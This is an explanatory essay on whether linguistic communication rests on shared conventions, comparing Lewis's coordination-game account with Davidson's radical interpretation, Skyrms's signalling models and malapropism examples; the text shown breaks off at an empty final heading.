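# Communication without shared conventions, and how mutual expectations fix meaning

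## What is a convention of language, and why would communication need one?

A convention is a regularity of behaviour that people keep to because they expect one another to, although another regularity would have served them as well. Driving on the right is the usual example. Many philosophers think words work the same way. English speakers call a certain animal a cow because other English speakers do, and they would be no worse off if they all called it a wolf. The American philosopher David Lewis gave this idea its standard form in his book *Convention* (1969) and revised it in a 1975 paper, "Languages and Language". Donald Davidson, another American philosopher, argued instead that people can understand each other without shared conventions, and that they need a language before they can have conventions.

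In Plato's dialogue *Cratylus*, Hermogenes maintains that only speakers' usage makes a name correct, while Cratylus holds that each thing has a name that belongs to it by nature. Virtually all philosophers now side with Hermogenes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007). Apart from a few words like "cuckoo", nothing about a word's sound fits it for the thing it names. Lewis and Davidson disagree about whether convention explains anything further, in particular whether a hearer understands a speaker because they share a convention.

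### Agreeing on words without words

The conventions of language are hard to explain as agreements, although that is how most people first think of conventions. The agreement that sets up a language has to be made in an earlier language, and that language needs an earlier agreement. Rousseau, Bertrand Russell and W. V. Quine all pressed this regress. Rousseau noticed that if people had swapped gestures for speech by common consent, somebody would have needed speech to propose it. In 1921, Russell mocked the idea by imagining a parliament of "hitherto speechless elders" who meet and resolve to call a cow a cow. Quine, who supervised Lewis's dissertation, asked what convention could be "when there can be no thought of convening".

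John Locke's notion of a tacit agreement, where things are as if people had agreed although nobody has, doesn't help much. It leaves "as if" unexplained, and the imagined parties still have no language to deliberate in. Some philosophers concluded from the regress that language does not rest on convention at all. Lewis concluded instead that conventions do not rest on agreement, and set out to explain what they do rest on.

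### Two restaurants

He started from the coordination problem, an idea he took from the economist Thomas Schelling. In a coordination problem, people want their choices to match, and more than one way of matching would do. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, A and B want to have dinner together at one of two restaurants but can't contact each other beforehand. Neither cares which restaurant they eat at, as long as the other is there. In each cell of the table, the first number is the outcome's value to A and the second is its value to B.

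| | B goes to Luigi's | B goes to Fabio's |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes to Luigi's** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A goes to Fabio's** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two cells are good for both people. Each is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither person could do better by changing only their own choice. But the table gives A no reason to prefer one of these cells to the other, so A has to guess what B will do. If A thinks B will be at Luigi's with probability *p*, then going to Luigi's is worth *p* to A and going to Fabio's is worth 1 − *p*, so A should go to Luigi's whenever *p* is above one half. B is in the same position, so A's guess about what B will do is partly a guess about what B guesses A will do, and so on.

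People sometimes coordinate by doing different things. When a phone call drops, one person has to call back while the other waits, or both get a busy signal. Lepore and Stone, in *David Lewis on Convention*, report Lewis's recollection that in Oberlin, where he grew up, the original caller redialed. They also repeat an example Lewis borrowed from David Hume, in which two men rowing a boat settle into a common rhythm through small adjustments, without discussing the pace.

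### Lewis's definition

For Lewis, a convention is a solution to a recurring coordination problem. His definition has several clauses, each of which rules something out.

A convention first requires a regularity, meaning that everyone in the population does the same kind of thing in a certain recurring situation. Eating, sleeping and breathing are regularities but not conventions, so Lewis adds that everyone expects everyone else to conform. Together with the preferences described next, this expectation gives each driver a reason to keep right. If the drivers of some town kept right only because the left lane was full of potholes, they would have a regularity and quite possibly an expectation, but each would have the same reason to keep right if no one else were on the road.

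The clauses on preference require that people have roughly the same preferences over the possible combinations of actions, and that each person prefer that everyone conform if all but one already do. This is a stronger condition than a Nash equilibrium. When everyone else drives on the right, I would lose by driving on the left, and I also don't want anyone else to drive on the left. A custom of leaving things with whoever already has them may not meet this condition, because I may have good reason to respect the custom and still be delighted if you handed me your bicycle. The economist Robert Sugden and the philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf think such customs are still conventions, and would drop the clause.

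There must also be some other regularity, incompatible with the present one, that everyone would equally have preferred to follow if nearly everyone else had followed it. This condition is what makes a convention arbitrary.

Finally, all of this must be common knowledge: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* distinguishes this from mutual knowledge with the example of a class whose instructor is going to be late. Every student may know this, yet each may think she is the only one who does. An announcement to the whole room would make it common knowledge. Lewis did not require people to think through the endless series. As Armstrong (2015) explains in *Coordination, Triangulation, and Language Use*, they need only have *reason* to believe each further step, should the question come up.

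Critics have disputed nearly every clause of Lewis's definition. Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society whose members believe, on religious grounds, that theirs is the only possible language. Because they know of no alternative, Lewis's definition implies that they have no convention, though their words are plainly as arbitrary as anyone's. Margaret Gilbert pointed out that the convention of sending a thank-you note after a dinner party may survive in a circle where hardly anyone still sends one. Lewis himself relaxed the definition to allow some exceptions. Burge's objection is more serious, since it suggests that Lewis credited ordinary speakers with a better understanding of their own practice than they need to have. But it doesn't challenge the central idea that conventions are arbitrary solutions to coordination problems in groups. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) still takes this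 idea as the core of the account, preserved in later work.

### Starting without an agreement

A group can settle on one solution without meeting to agree on it. Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet a friend in New York on a given day if they couldn't arrange it beforehand. Most chose noon at Grand Central Station. Nothing in the problem favours that answer over many others, but it stands out, and people count on it standing out to their friend too. Schelling called such an option a focal point, and Lewis called it salient.

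A convention can start from salience and continue by precedent. Suppose A and B both try Luigi's on the first Friday, perhaps because it has the larger sign, perhaps by luck. On the second Friday Luigi's now stands out because they met there last time. After a few months each expects the other at Luigi's, and each knows that the other expects it. They then have a convention, and neither needed to say a word to establish it. A grunt or a gesture that once happened to get the right response can become a convention in the same way. This is Lewis's answer to the regress, and it works against the regress as Russell and Quine put it, because they had assumed that a convention needs an agreement.

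Gilbert objected that an option's standing out gives me no reason to take it unless I already expect you to take it too. Sugden raised a related problem for precedent. Suppose A and B have met at Luigi's on five Fridays, all of them rainy, and on the sixth Friday the sun is out. The precedent could be "go to Luigi's" or "go to Luigi's when it rains", since both fit everything that has happened so far. A and B will meet only if the same continuation strikes both of them as natural, which is a new coordination problem. Sugden concluded that people must already share some standards for what counts as continuing in the same way. Lewis can accept this, because shared human psychology is not a prior language, but it means the parties to a convention have to be alike in ways that the convention did not produce.

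The philosopher Brian Skyrms thinks chance can take the place of salience. In his models, a population plays a signalling game repeatedly, and more successful strategies become more common. In certain games, the population almost always ends up with a working signal system, and which one it gets depends only on its starting state. Justin Bruner, Cailin O'Connor and colleagues had people play several small-group signalling games in 2018, and the Stanford Encyclopedia reports that their behaviour fitted the models well. This is some evidence that simple signals can become established without much reasoning about other minds. Sugden replies that the modellers have tacitly assumed that everyone already sorts past plays in the same way.

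### From lanterns to sentences

Lewis extended the idea from dinner to language with the story of Paul Revere, the American revolutionary. The sexton of a Boston church can see how the British troops are coming, but Revere, who has to raise the alarm, can't. In Longfellow's poem the sexton hangs one lantern in the belfry if they come by land and two if by sea. The opposite code would have worked equally well, provided both men used it. This too is a coordination problem with two solutions, but here each man chooses a policy. The sexton chooses what to hang in which circumstances, and Revere chooses what to do about each thing he might see. Once their policies match, one lantern means that the British are coming by land.

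The sexton hangs one lantern when the attack is by land, and Revere prepares for a land attack when he sees it. Lepore and Stone point out that nothing in the case decides whether the lantern means "the attack is by land" or "defend the roads". They give the example of "There's a bug on your back!" and "Swat the bug!". People would use either sentence in the same situation and hope for the same response, but the sentences don't mean the same thing.

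Lewis therefore needed more structure to account for full languages. He treated a language as a function that pairs each sentence with the set of possible worlds in which it is true. A possible world is a complete way things might have been. English pairs "It is raining" with the worlds where it is raining at the time and place of speaking. There are infinitely many such functions, including one just like English except that it pairs "It is raining" with the worlds where it is snowing. Lewis argued that a population uses one of these languages, L, rather than another when it has a convention of truthfulness and trust in L, which people keep up because they want to communicate. Being truthful in L means trying never to utter a sentence that is not true in L, and being trusting in L means believing that the sentences other people utter are true in L.

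Suppose I tell you it's raining. I use those words because it is raining and I expect you to take them to mean that. You reach for an umbrella because you expect me to use them only when it is raining. Each of us has a reason to follow the convention because we expect the other to follow it, much as drivers keep to one side of the road because they expect other drivers to do the same.

*Language Use Without Trust*, by Schwarz, notes that Lewis's 1969 book had only a convention of truthfulness, and that Lewis added trust in 1975. Schwarz doubts that he needed to. If I already expect you to say "it's raining" only when you believe it, I will believe you whenever I think you are in a position to know, and when I think you aren't, I shouldn't believe you anyway. Adding trust also meant changing the definition of convention, because believing what someone tells you is not an action, and people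 do not choose their beliefs by asking what they would prefer. Lewis therefore added the condition that expecting others to conform gives everyone a good reason to conform, and he allowed that reason to be either evidence for a belief or a motive for an action.

Wayne Davis and Bernard Williams objected to this account because they doubted that people are truthful and trusting in general. Truthfulness does seem less self-sustaining than driving on the right, because nearly every driver wants to avoid a crash, whereas a liar has more reason to lie when he knows that others trust him.

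Another difficulty, which Lewis acknowledged, is that some sentences have a meaning even though nobody would ever use them seriously, for example because they are four hundred words long. If someone did say one, we would suspect a bet or a joke and would not simply believe it. There is therefore no practice of trust in that sentence, yet a patient listener could work out its meaning from the words and the grammar. This suggests that conventions, if they fix meaning, apply to words and ways of combining them. Davis has built a theory of that kind.

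Jackman (1999), in *Convention and Language*, bases the last objection on Hilary Putnam's admission that he could not tell an elm from a beech. Everything Putnam knew enough to say about elms, such as that they are deciduous, would also be true in a language with the two words swapped, so his efforts to be truthful fit both languages equally well. We still take him to mean elms by "elm". Jackman argues that we do so because we already assume he shares our language, which is what Lewis was trying to explain.

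### What the words mean and what the speaker means

A guest at a party tells the host that it's raining, meaning that she would like a lift home, though her sentence means only that it is raining. Paul Grice, the British philosopher who did most to distinguish what a speaker means from what her sentence means, started from the speaker. In a simplified version of his account, a speaker means something by an utterance if she intends her audience to believe it, and intends them to do so by recognising that intention.

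Telling someone something depends on their recognizing what you intend. Suppose I leave a dripping umbrella in your hall so that you will conclude it's raining. I intend you to form that belief, but my plan works just as well if you never notice it, so I haven't told you anything. When I say to your face that it's raining, you come to believe it by recognizing that I intend you to.

Grice said little about how hearers recognise such intentions so reliably, and convention could help explain this. Stephen Schiffer and Jonathan Bennett each proposed, roughly, that in a given population a sentence means that it is raining if the population has a convention of using it to mean, in Grice's sense, that it is raining. On this view, what speakers mean depends on what they think, and convention turns what speakers mean into what sentences mean. Schiffer later gave up on the programme, partly because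 critics kept finding ordinary remarks whose speakers had no such elaborate intentions.

People can also mean things that no convention covers. They coin words, or use old ones in a new sense for a single afternoon, and their friends understand them. Lepore and Stone describe such improvised meaning as coordinated without being conventional. Whereas hints like the guest's build on an ordinary reading of the words, here the speaker improvises what Davidson called first meaning, the meaning she intends her listeners to give the words before any hint or irony builds on it.

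### Interpreting a stranger

Davidson asked what a hearer would need to know to understand another person's speech, and what evidence could give her that knowledge without assuming some of it at the start. He imagined an interpreter who has no dictionary, no translator and no idea what any of a speaker's words mean, and he called her task radical interpretation. The thought experiment descends from one of Quine's, in which a linguist sees a rabbit run past, hears a local say "Gavagai", and begins a translation manual. Davidson's interpreter instead wants to state the conditions in the world under which the speaker's sentences are true.

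Suppose a speaker called Kurt says "Es regnet" on Saturday at noon, and the interpreter notes that it is raining where he is. She does not know what he means or what he believes, but Davidson allows her to recognise that he holds the sentence true. According to Gross, in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*, Davidson's method rests on evidence about which sentences a speaker holds true, or prefers true, in which circumstances.

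She has observed that Kurt holds the sentence true, but this depends both on what it means and on what he believes about the weather, and she knows neither. If "Es regnet" meant that the sun was out, and Kurt wrongly believed that it was, he would have behaved in the same way. To get any further, she assumes that Kurt is right about the weather. She credits him with the belief she would have if she were standing where he is, which leaves only the meaning of the sentence to work out.

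This is half of what Davidson called the principle of charity. The other half is the assumption that Kurt's beliefs are mostly logically consistent. Despite its name, the principle doesn't involve kindness. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains that Davidson thought an interpreter would find nothing to interpret in a creature whose behaviour had no discernible consistency.

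Once the interpreter has provisionally fixed Kurt's belief, she can propose a truth condition: "Es regnet" is true, when a speaker utters it at a time, if and only if it is raining near that speaker at that time. Many rival proposals, such as "the sky is grey" or "the street is wet", also fit what happened on Saturday. On Tuesday the sky is grey but it isn't raining, and Kurt won't accept the sentence. On Thursday a burst water main floods the street under a clear sky, and he still won't accept it. His refusals rule out these two rivals but are consistent with the proposal about rain.

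If Kurt sits behind a closed curtain on a sunny day, hears a neighbour's hose against the window, and says "Es regnet", the interpreter can keep her theory of what his words mean. Anyone in his chair would have thought it was raining, so she can treat what he said as a reasonable mistake. She starts with the principle of charity, assuming that Kurt's beliefs are true, but she can drop that assumption on a particular point when what she knows about him makes an error the better explanation.

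A single sentence gives the interpreter too little evidence to settle what Kurt means. "Schnee ist weiss" is true and grass is green, so it is logically correct that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if grass is green. The rest of Kurt's talk reveals the mistake, as when he points at a snowdrift and says "Das ist Schnee". The interpreter is testing a theory of all his sentences together, in which each word has to make the same contribution wherever it appears. Even then, Davidson accepted, following Quine, that more than one theory would fit the evidence equally well. He did not think this left Kurt's words without meaning, and the Internet Encyclopedia compares the choice between such theories to the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius.

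The interpreter never had to find out whether Kurt's neighbours talk as he does. In his more careful statements, Davidson made the target of interpretation one person's speech over one stretch of time. The interpreter and Kurt also didn't share a way of using words when she began. If the procedure can succeed, understanding doesn't seem to require a convention between speaker and hearer. A defender of Lewis will ask whether it can succeed, and whether anything like it happens when two German speakers discuss the weather. But Lewis's own account also needs people to understand one another a few times before they have a convention, because otherwise they would have no precedent to follow. Lewis thought these early successes lead to a convention, while Davidson thought that communication could, in principle, consist entirely of such successes.

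Davidson (1997), in *Komunikacja i konwencje*, the Polish translation of his essay "Communication and Convention", begins by comparing speech with card games and eating. All three visibly involve conventions. Nobody could explain what a card game is without giving its rules, but one can explain eating without mentioning table manners. Davidson asks which of the two speech resembles, and so whether its conventions make communication possible or only make it easier.

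## Does language rest on conventions, or conventions on language?

Davidson holds that conventions help people talk but are not necessary for speech. Armstrong illustrates this view by comparing conventions to forks, which help people eat.

Davidson accepts that talk is full of conventions, such as saying "good morning" whatever the morning is like. He also accepts that the word English speakers use for cows is arbitrary. But an arbitrary choice need not be conventional. A man who always keeps his keys in his left pocket could just as well have chosen the right, but he follows no convention, because it makes no difference to him where other people keep theirs.

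Davidson asks whether any convention helps explain what meaning is by connecting the meanings of words with what speakers want, believe and intend. He considers three compatible proposals. A convention might tie a sentence's grammatical mood (declarative, imperative or interrogative) to what the speaker is doing with it, such as asserting, ordering or asking. It might tie each sentence to a purpose, or individual words to the things they apply to.

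### The actor and the fire

Michael Dummett, the Oxford philosopher who argued with Davidson about convention for two decades, held that, except in special contexts, hearers follow a general convention of taking someone who utters a declarative sentence to intend to say something true.

Dummett's argument began from the work of the Polish logician Alfred Tarski, who had shown how to define truth for one formal language at a time by stating when each of its sentences is true. Dummett compared this with defining what it is to win at one game after another. A newcomer to chess could learn a list of the final positions that count as a win for White without learning that White is trying to reach one of them. The list would be just as accurate if both players were trying to lose. Similarly, a definition can sort a language's sentences into true and false without showing that speakers aim to say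 true ones. Dummett thought a convention of assertion supplied that aim.

Davidson agreed that something was missing. If someone gives you a Tarski-style definition of truth and says it fits the language of people you have just met, you can't tell from the definition alone whether it does. But he could find nothing in speech that has the role winning has in chess. Chess players normally want to win, and even one who doesn't has to present himself as trying, so his opponent can fairly complain on finding out that he wasn't. The rules completely settle what counts as a win, and people can want to win for its own sake. Telling the truth has at most one of these three features. A theory of truth may settle which sentences are true, but people often utter sentences without wanting, or pretending to want, to say anything true, and Davidson thought that nobody utters true sentences as an end in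 itself.

Asserting comes closer. Someone who asserts that the shop is shut presents herself as believing it, even if she is lying. Still, assertion has no agreed rules like those that determine when a chess player has given checkmate. Davidson adds that even if everyone accepted a list of conditions for assertion, this wouldn't show that the conditions were conventional, since everyone also agrees that a horse has four legs, and that isn't a convention.

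The German logician Gottlob Frege noticed that ordinary language has no word or sign used simply to assert something, and he added one to his logical notation. Davidson asks why nobody had invented such a sign before. He imagines an actor playing a man who warns others of a fire. The actor, trying to be as convincing as he can, shouts "Fire!" and tells them to look at the smoke. Then the theatre really catches fire. He repeats the warning, this time to the audience, but they stay in their seats. Frege's sign wouldn't help. If English had one, the actor would already have been using it in the scene, because the man he is playing would have used it.

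Any other mark of sincerity would fail too, since every liar would adopt it. Davidson concludes that there is no convention of sincerity. He also rejects the idea that the stage itself is a conventional sign that nobody on it is asserting anything. If it were, we could also put that sign into words, and no actor would ever say those words.

Green, in *Assertion and Convention*, separates whether convention is necessary for asserting from whether it is sufficient. The actor example bears mainly on sufficiency, because it shows that no sign can guarantee an assertion. Dummett never claimed that one could, and his exception for special contexts seems to cover theatres. Forgers copy whatever mark a central bank prints on its notes, but genuine notes are still money by convention. So Dummett can still say that declarative sentences are, by convention, the ordinary means of asserting, and that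 a theatre audience has good reason not to apply the ordinary expectation.

Davidson replies that such a convention couldn't explain what the moods mean. On stage, "The house is on fire" differs in meaning from "Is the house on fire?" exactly as it does in the street. A convention that applies only in ordinary circumstances can't be the source of a difference that exists in all circumstances. This seems right, though it leaves room for a modest convention about what people usually do with declarative sentences. Davidson himself thought that mood and action were connected. In his view, the literal meaning of an imperative sentence presents its own utterance as an order, truly or falsely.

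### What a sentence is for

Perhaps each sentence gets its meaning from the purpose people made it for. Davidson's example is "Eat your eggplant". One might say that English has this sentence to get people to eat their eggplant, and that anyone who grasped this purpose would know what the sentence means. The idea is attractive because wanting someone to eat a vegetable has nothing to do with language. If purposes like that settled meanings, philosophers could explain meaning without assuming it.

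A speaker's intention to be understood in a particular sense can't explain what her words mean. Anyone who says "Eat your eggplant" in its normal sense intends her hearer to take the words in that sense, but nobody can describe this intention without mentioning what the words mean. The explanation has to start from a purpose beyond language, such as getting the eggplant eaten.

But people use the sentence, with the same meaning, for any number of such purposes. A father may say it to look strict in front of his mother-in-law while hoping that his daughter will leave the eggplant for him. A convention would have to pick out the occasions on which the speaker's purpose does reveal the meaning, in a way that both speaker and hearer could recognise. Those are the sincere occasions, when the speaker really wants what she seems to be asking for, and Davidson has already argued that no convention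 marks sincerity.

One could instead say that the sentence means whatever its purpose would be if the speaker were sincere. Davidson allows that this captures a true relation between meaning, sincerity and intention, but it gives a hearer no public test to apply. The hearer has to understand "Eat your eggplant" before he can work out what a sincere speaker of it would want.

Davidson calls this independence of meaning from purpose the autonomy of meaning, and considers it essential to language. A sentence's literal meaning doesn't determine a speaker's purpose in using it, and a purpose described without mentioning language doesn't determine what the sentence means. The party guest who wanted a lift home could say "It's raining" to get one, and another guest could say it to fill a silence. Lying also depends on this independence. A liar who says that the bridge is safe succeeds only if his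 hearer gives the words their usual meaning, though his purpose is the opposite of what they would suggest.

The linguist Noam Chomsky, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups with Davidson as a critic of linguistic convention, had reached a similar conclusion. He pointed out that people use words with strict meanings when they are only clarifying their own thoughts, with no audience to persuade. Davidson agreed with the conclusion but thought the reason irrelevant. Somebody clarifying her thoughts still has a purpose beyond language, but no one can work out from that purpose what her words mean.

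Some philosophers have suggested that children need a background of honest assertions and orders to learn what sentences mean. Davidson doubted this, since children learn a great deal of language from games, stories and pretending. He didn't think learning to talk could depend so heavily on whether a child happens to have earnest parents.

Davidson's argument works well against a convention that ties individual sentences to purposes. It works less well against Lewis, whose convention of truthfulness and trust covers a whole language and tolerates exceptions, so he can count the liar as one. Lewis needs people to be truthful often enough for their hearers to rely on it. Davidson's examples show only that people aren't always truthful and that no sign reveals when they are.

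### Does anything have to repeat?

The remaining proposal, that English speakers use "cow" for cows by convention, seems obvious, and Davidson doesn't dispute it. He doubts some details of Lewis's definition of convention, but he assumes for the sake of argument that speakers of the same language satisfy every clause of it, and asks how much this explains.

A convention needs a regularity, so he looks for one that communication requires. Speaker and hearer meaning the same things by the same sentences doesn't qualify, because a person who speaks only French can converse with one who speaks only Armenian if each understands the other's language. Something similar happens on a smaller scale all the time, because no two people know exactly the same names or attach exactly the same meanings to their words.

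Communication requires the speaker and hearer to give the speaker's words the same meaning. She must also intend him to interpret them that way, and have good reason to expect that he will. Davidson admits that this is quite close to Lewis's account, since it involves two people, matching interpretations and expectations about each other. But a convention is a regularity, so it would also require the pair to keep interpreting similar sounds in the same way from one occasion to the next, and Davidson sees no reason why they must. Even if they begin with different ideas of what her words mean, the hearer may still be able to work out her intended meaning from what she says and how and where she says it, as happens when someone uses the wrong word and everyone understands her anyway.

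The hearer has to know a good deal about what to expect, and the speaker has to have some idea of how the hearer will use her clues. Davidson thinks such general knowledge is hard to reduce to rules and even harder to reduce to conventions.

Davidson grants that nobody could manage everyday life without conventions. A passenger telling a taxi driver where to go doesn't have time to work out the driver's language from scratch, so she assumes that he learned to talk much as she did, and revises the assumption if he sets off in the wrong direction. Davidson calls knowledge of conventions "a practical crutch to interpretation", a phrase that Abreu examines closely in *Temperate Semantic Conventionalism*. Davidson says we could in theory have done without this knowledge from the start.

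In *Critical notice of Davidson's Inquiries into Truth and Interpretation*, Bennett (1985) suspects that there are more rules than Davidson allows. Hearers who have never compared notes tend to repair the same faulty sentence in the same way, which suggests they are unconsciously applying shared rules. But Bennett also offers what he considers a better argument for Davidson's conclusion. Suppose a man says "connive" to mean "conspire", wrongly believing that his hearer normally uses it that way. She understands him because she believes he has made a mistake. He relies on a false belief about her, while she relies on a belief he doesn't share. A convention in Lewis's sense requires everyone to rely on the same facts and to know that everyone does, so these two have communicated without one.

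Armstrong defends Lewis by arguing that a convention can begin with a single use. Suppose you meet a stranger walking his dog, the dog jumps up, and he tells you that Mupsy loves to greet people with a lick. You had never heard the name, but from then on each of you expects the other to use it for that dog. Armstrong counts this as a convention even if you never meet again, because he thinks a convention requires a commitment to do the same thing if the situation comes up again, whether or not it ever does. He concedes that the new convention can't explain how you understood the name the first time. He says matching expectations explain that, as they also explain ordinary conventional talk. Davidson could accept nearly all of this, because it explains understanding by expectations and treats the convention as a result of them.

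Abreu's objection is harder to accommodate. The radical interpreter who worked out what Kurt meant by "Es regnet" began without any convention, but she needed Kurt to keep using the words in the same way. Davidson says elsewhere that the best a speaker can do for such an interpreter is to apply a limited stock of sounds consistently. By the time she is confident of her theory, she and Kurt both associate the sentence with rain, each expects the other to, and each has reason to think that the other knows this. Another sentence would have served them equally well. Abreu concludes that they were making a convention, even though they seemed to be communicating without one. He argues that cases of misused words don't help Davidson either, because a hearer can usually make sense of the odd word only by taking the words around it in the ordinary way.

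Abreu is right that Davidson's examples show only that people can do without particular conventions, not that they could do without all of them at once. But Kurt's consistency is not yet a convention between him and the interpreter, because it is a fact about him alone and predates her arrival. She needs his regularity to understand him, and the convention comes afterwards. Repetition therefore looks less dispensable than Davidson suggests, but whether people could do without conventions between them is still an open question.

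### The missing premises

At the very end of the essay, Davidson says that philosophers who make convention a necessary part of language have things backwards, and that language is a condition for having conventions. He gives the argument in a few lines and refers readers to an earlier essay, "Thought and Talk" (1975), for a premise he doesn't defend. Written out in full, it goes roughly like this:

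1. People who share a convention follow it because they expect the others to follow it, and they have reason to believe that the others expect the same of them.
2. So they must be capable of beliefs about what other people believe.
3. Only a creature with a language can have beliefs about what others believe.
4. So only creatures with a language can share a convention.

If communication by language doesn't itself require convention, the dependence runs in one direction only.

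Lewis would resist the third step, since on his account people can build a convention on precedent without speaking. That answers the regress about agreement, but Davidson doubts that creatures without language could have the expectations that a convention requires. Hume's two rowers find their rhythm without words, but they already know how to talk. Their example shows that a convention can start without an exchange of words, but not whether it could start among creatures without language.

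Davidson goes further than the third step, since he thinks that a creature without a language has no beliefs at all. In "Thought and Talk" he argues that nobody can believe something without understanding that she might be mistaken, which requires some idea of a belief as something that can be true or false. He says people need that idea to interpret one another, as the interpreter did when she attributed Kurt's remark behind the curtain to a mistake. He also thinks the idea can arise only among people who interpret one another. In later work he tied it to triangulation, in which two creatures react to the same object and to each other.

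Many people find this hard to believe about dogs. In a story Davidson took from the philosopher Norman Malcolm, a dog chases a cat, which runs towards an oak but at the last moment goes up a nearby maple. The dog barks up the oak. Surely the dog thinks the cat is in the oak, and it can be wrong about this without having any thoughts about being wrong. Davidson asks exactly what the dog believes. The oak may also be the oldest tree in sight, and nothing the dog does shows whether it thinks of the tree as an oak or as the oldest tree. This is a real difficulty, but it may show only that the dog's beliefs are less definite than ours.

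The first and second steps are also weaker than they look. A driver who expects others to keep right has a belief about what they will do, but needn't have any view about what they believe. Lewis brings in beliefs about beliefs by requiring common knowledge. Some of his critics would drop that requirement, which would allow conventions among creatures that merely predict each other's behaviour. Davidson would then have to rely on his stronger claim that there are no beliefs at all without language.

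Evidence from infants bears on the narrower claim. In an experiment that Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon published in 2005, 15-month-old infants watched a woman put a toy in one of two boxes. In some trials the toy then moved to the other box without her seeing. The infants looked longer when she reached for the box that now held the toy, as though they had expected her to act on her false belief. Attempts to repeat such findings have had mixed results, so the findings don't settle the matter. If they hold up, children keep track of what others believe before they can say much themselves.

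Even if all four steps were sound, they wouldn't show that language came first. Davidson says that language requires beliefs and intentions and that they require language, so on his view thought and speech have to arise together, and conventions might arise with them. The claim that Lewis had things backwards therefore depends on the earlier argument that communication can do without conventions, which is secure only for particular words on particular occasions.

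### A code between two learners

Another way to test the claim that conventions need language is to see how much of a convention can arise among things that don't think. In the simplest case, Lewis's story of the lanterns, there are two states of the world (the British come by land or by sea), two signals (one lantern or two) and two acts (guarding the roads or guarding the shore). Suppose land and sea attacks are equally likely, and the sender and receiver both succeed if the act fits the attack and both fail if it doesn't. The sender and receiver each have four possible policies. The table shows how often each pair of policies succeeds.

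| | One: roads; two: shore | One: shore; two: roads | Always roads | Always shore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Land: one; sea: two** | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| **Land: two; sea: one** | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| **Always one** | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| **Always two** | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Two of the sixteen pairs are perfect codes. Lewis called them signalling systems, and he thought people needed expectations about each other to settle on one. A sender and receiver can also get stuck. If the sender always hangs one lantern and the receiver always guards the roads, they succeed half the time, and neither can improve on that unless the other also changes policy.

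Skyrms wanted to know whether the players need expectations. Besides his models of whole populations, he studied pairs of learners that do nothing but repeat what has worked. In the model, the sender has two urns, one for land attacks and one for sea attacks. Each contains a ball marked "one lantern" and a ball marked "two lanterns". The receiver also has two urns, one for each signal, and each contains a ball marked "roads" and a ball marked "shore". When an attack comes, the sender draws a ball from the urn for that attack and hangs the number of lanterns marked on it. The receiver draws a ball from the urn for that signal and takes the action marked on it. Both then put their balls back, and if the action fitted the attack, each adds another ball of the kind just drawn to the same urn.

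At first each draw is equally likely to go either way, so they succeed half the time. Suppose the first attack comes by land, the sender hangs one lantern, and the receiver guards the roads. The sender's land urn now has two balls for one lantern and one for two lanterns, and the receiver's urn for one lantern has two balls for the roads and one for the shore. If the next attack comes by land, their chance of success is (⅔ × ⅔) + (⅓ × ½), or 11/18. If it comes by sea, their chance is (½ × ⅓) + (½ × ½), or 5/12, which is worse than before. Overall, their chance of success has risen only from one half to 37/72, or about 51 per cent.

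But the lucky first round has also changed how well each signal works in a sea attack. The receiver now guards the shore only a third of the time when it sees one lantern, but still half the time when it sees two. Two lanterns will therefore tend to earn more balls in the sea urn, although no one has yet used them successfully. As they do, they become a better sign of a sea attack, so the receiver succeeds more often by guarding the shore when it sees them. In 2009, Raffaele Argiento, Robin Pemantle, Skyrms and Stanislav Volkov proved that such learners approach one of the two perfect codes in the long run with probability one. By symmetry, they are equally likely to approach either code.

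The proof covers only a favourable case. If nine attacks in ten come by land, a receiver that always guards the roads already succeeds nine times in ten, and the pair may never develop a code. With three or more states, some pairs end up using one signal for two of them. The modeller has also decided in advance that the receiver goes to the same urn whenever it sees one lantern. Sugden thought such models take this kind of shared sorting for granted.

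Still, the finished code has much of what people mean by a convention. It is regular and arbitrary, and it lasts because it works for both sides. But urns have no expectations or beliefs, so the code isn't a convention in Lewis's sense, which requires each party to have expectations about the other. It also doesn't refute Davidson, whose conclusion was about practices that people keep up because of what they believe about each other.

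The learners also haven't acquired a language as Davidson understood it. A speaker can say "The British are coming by land" to mislead, rehearse or amuse, and the sentence keeps its meaning each time. The learners' single lantern has only one use, and its meaning is no different from its purpose. Davidson rejected the proposal that a signal's purpose gives it its meaning for "Eat your eggplant", but the proposal works for the lantern.

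The model does show that a weaker kind of convention can arise without speech or thought. Lewis's defenders could therefore give up his demanding conditions about what people know and still argue that convention came first, with language growing out of arbitrary practices that lasted because they worked. They would then have to explain how signals with one fixed use became sentences that people can use for anything, and the model, which has only two learners and four urns, doesn't explain that.

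## How do we understand words that are used wrongly or for the first time?

Mrs Malaprop, a character in Sheridan's comedy *The Rivals*, often misuses words. She boasts of "a nice derangement of epitaphs" when she means a nice arrangement of epithets, and audiences understand her without trouble. Davidson used mistakes like hers in *A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs* (1986) to argue that people do not rely on a language they all learned beforehand to understand one another.

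Philosophers had tended to neglect mistakes in the use of words. Jonathan Bennett wrote in 1976 that he doubted he had ever heard anyone shout "Water!" to warn of a fire, thinking that his hearers would expect him to mean fire. Davidson answered that this sort of thing happens all the time. His examples include the radio comedy writer Goodman Ace, who made remarks like "We're all cremated equal", and anyone who says "Lead the way and we'll precede". Hearers understand such remarks whether the speaker misuses the word on purpose, as Ace did, or by accident, as most people do.

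"Lead the way and we'll precede" is absurd in its usual sense, so the hearer realises that something is wrong, and "precede" sounds enough like "proceed" for her to guess what the speaker means. A similar sound isn't essential, since most of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky" makes sense on a first hearing although Carroll made up many of its words. It doesn't matter who is mistaken, either. When Davidson first read the article about Ace, he thought that "malaprop" was only the character's name and could not also be a common noun for her kind of mistake. He was wrong, but he understood the article, and he would have understood it just as well if the journalist had been wrong instead.

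### The meaning that comes first

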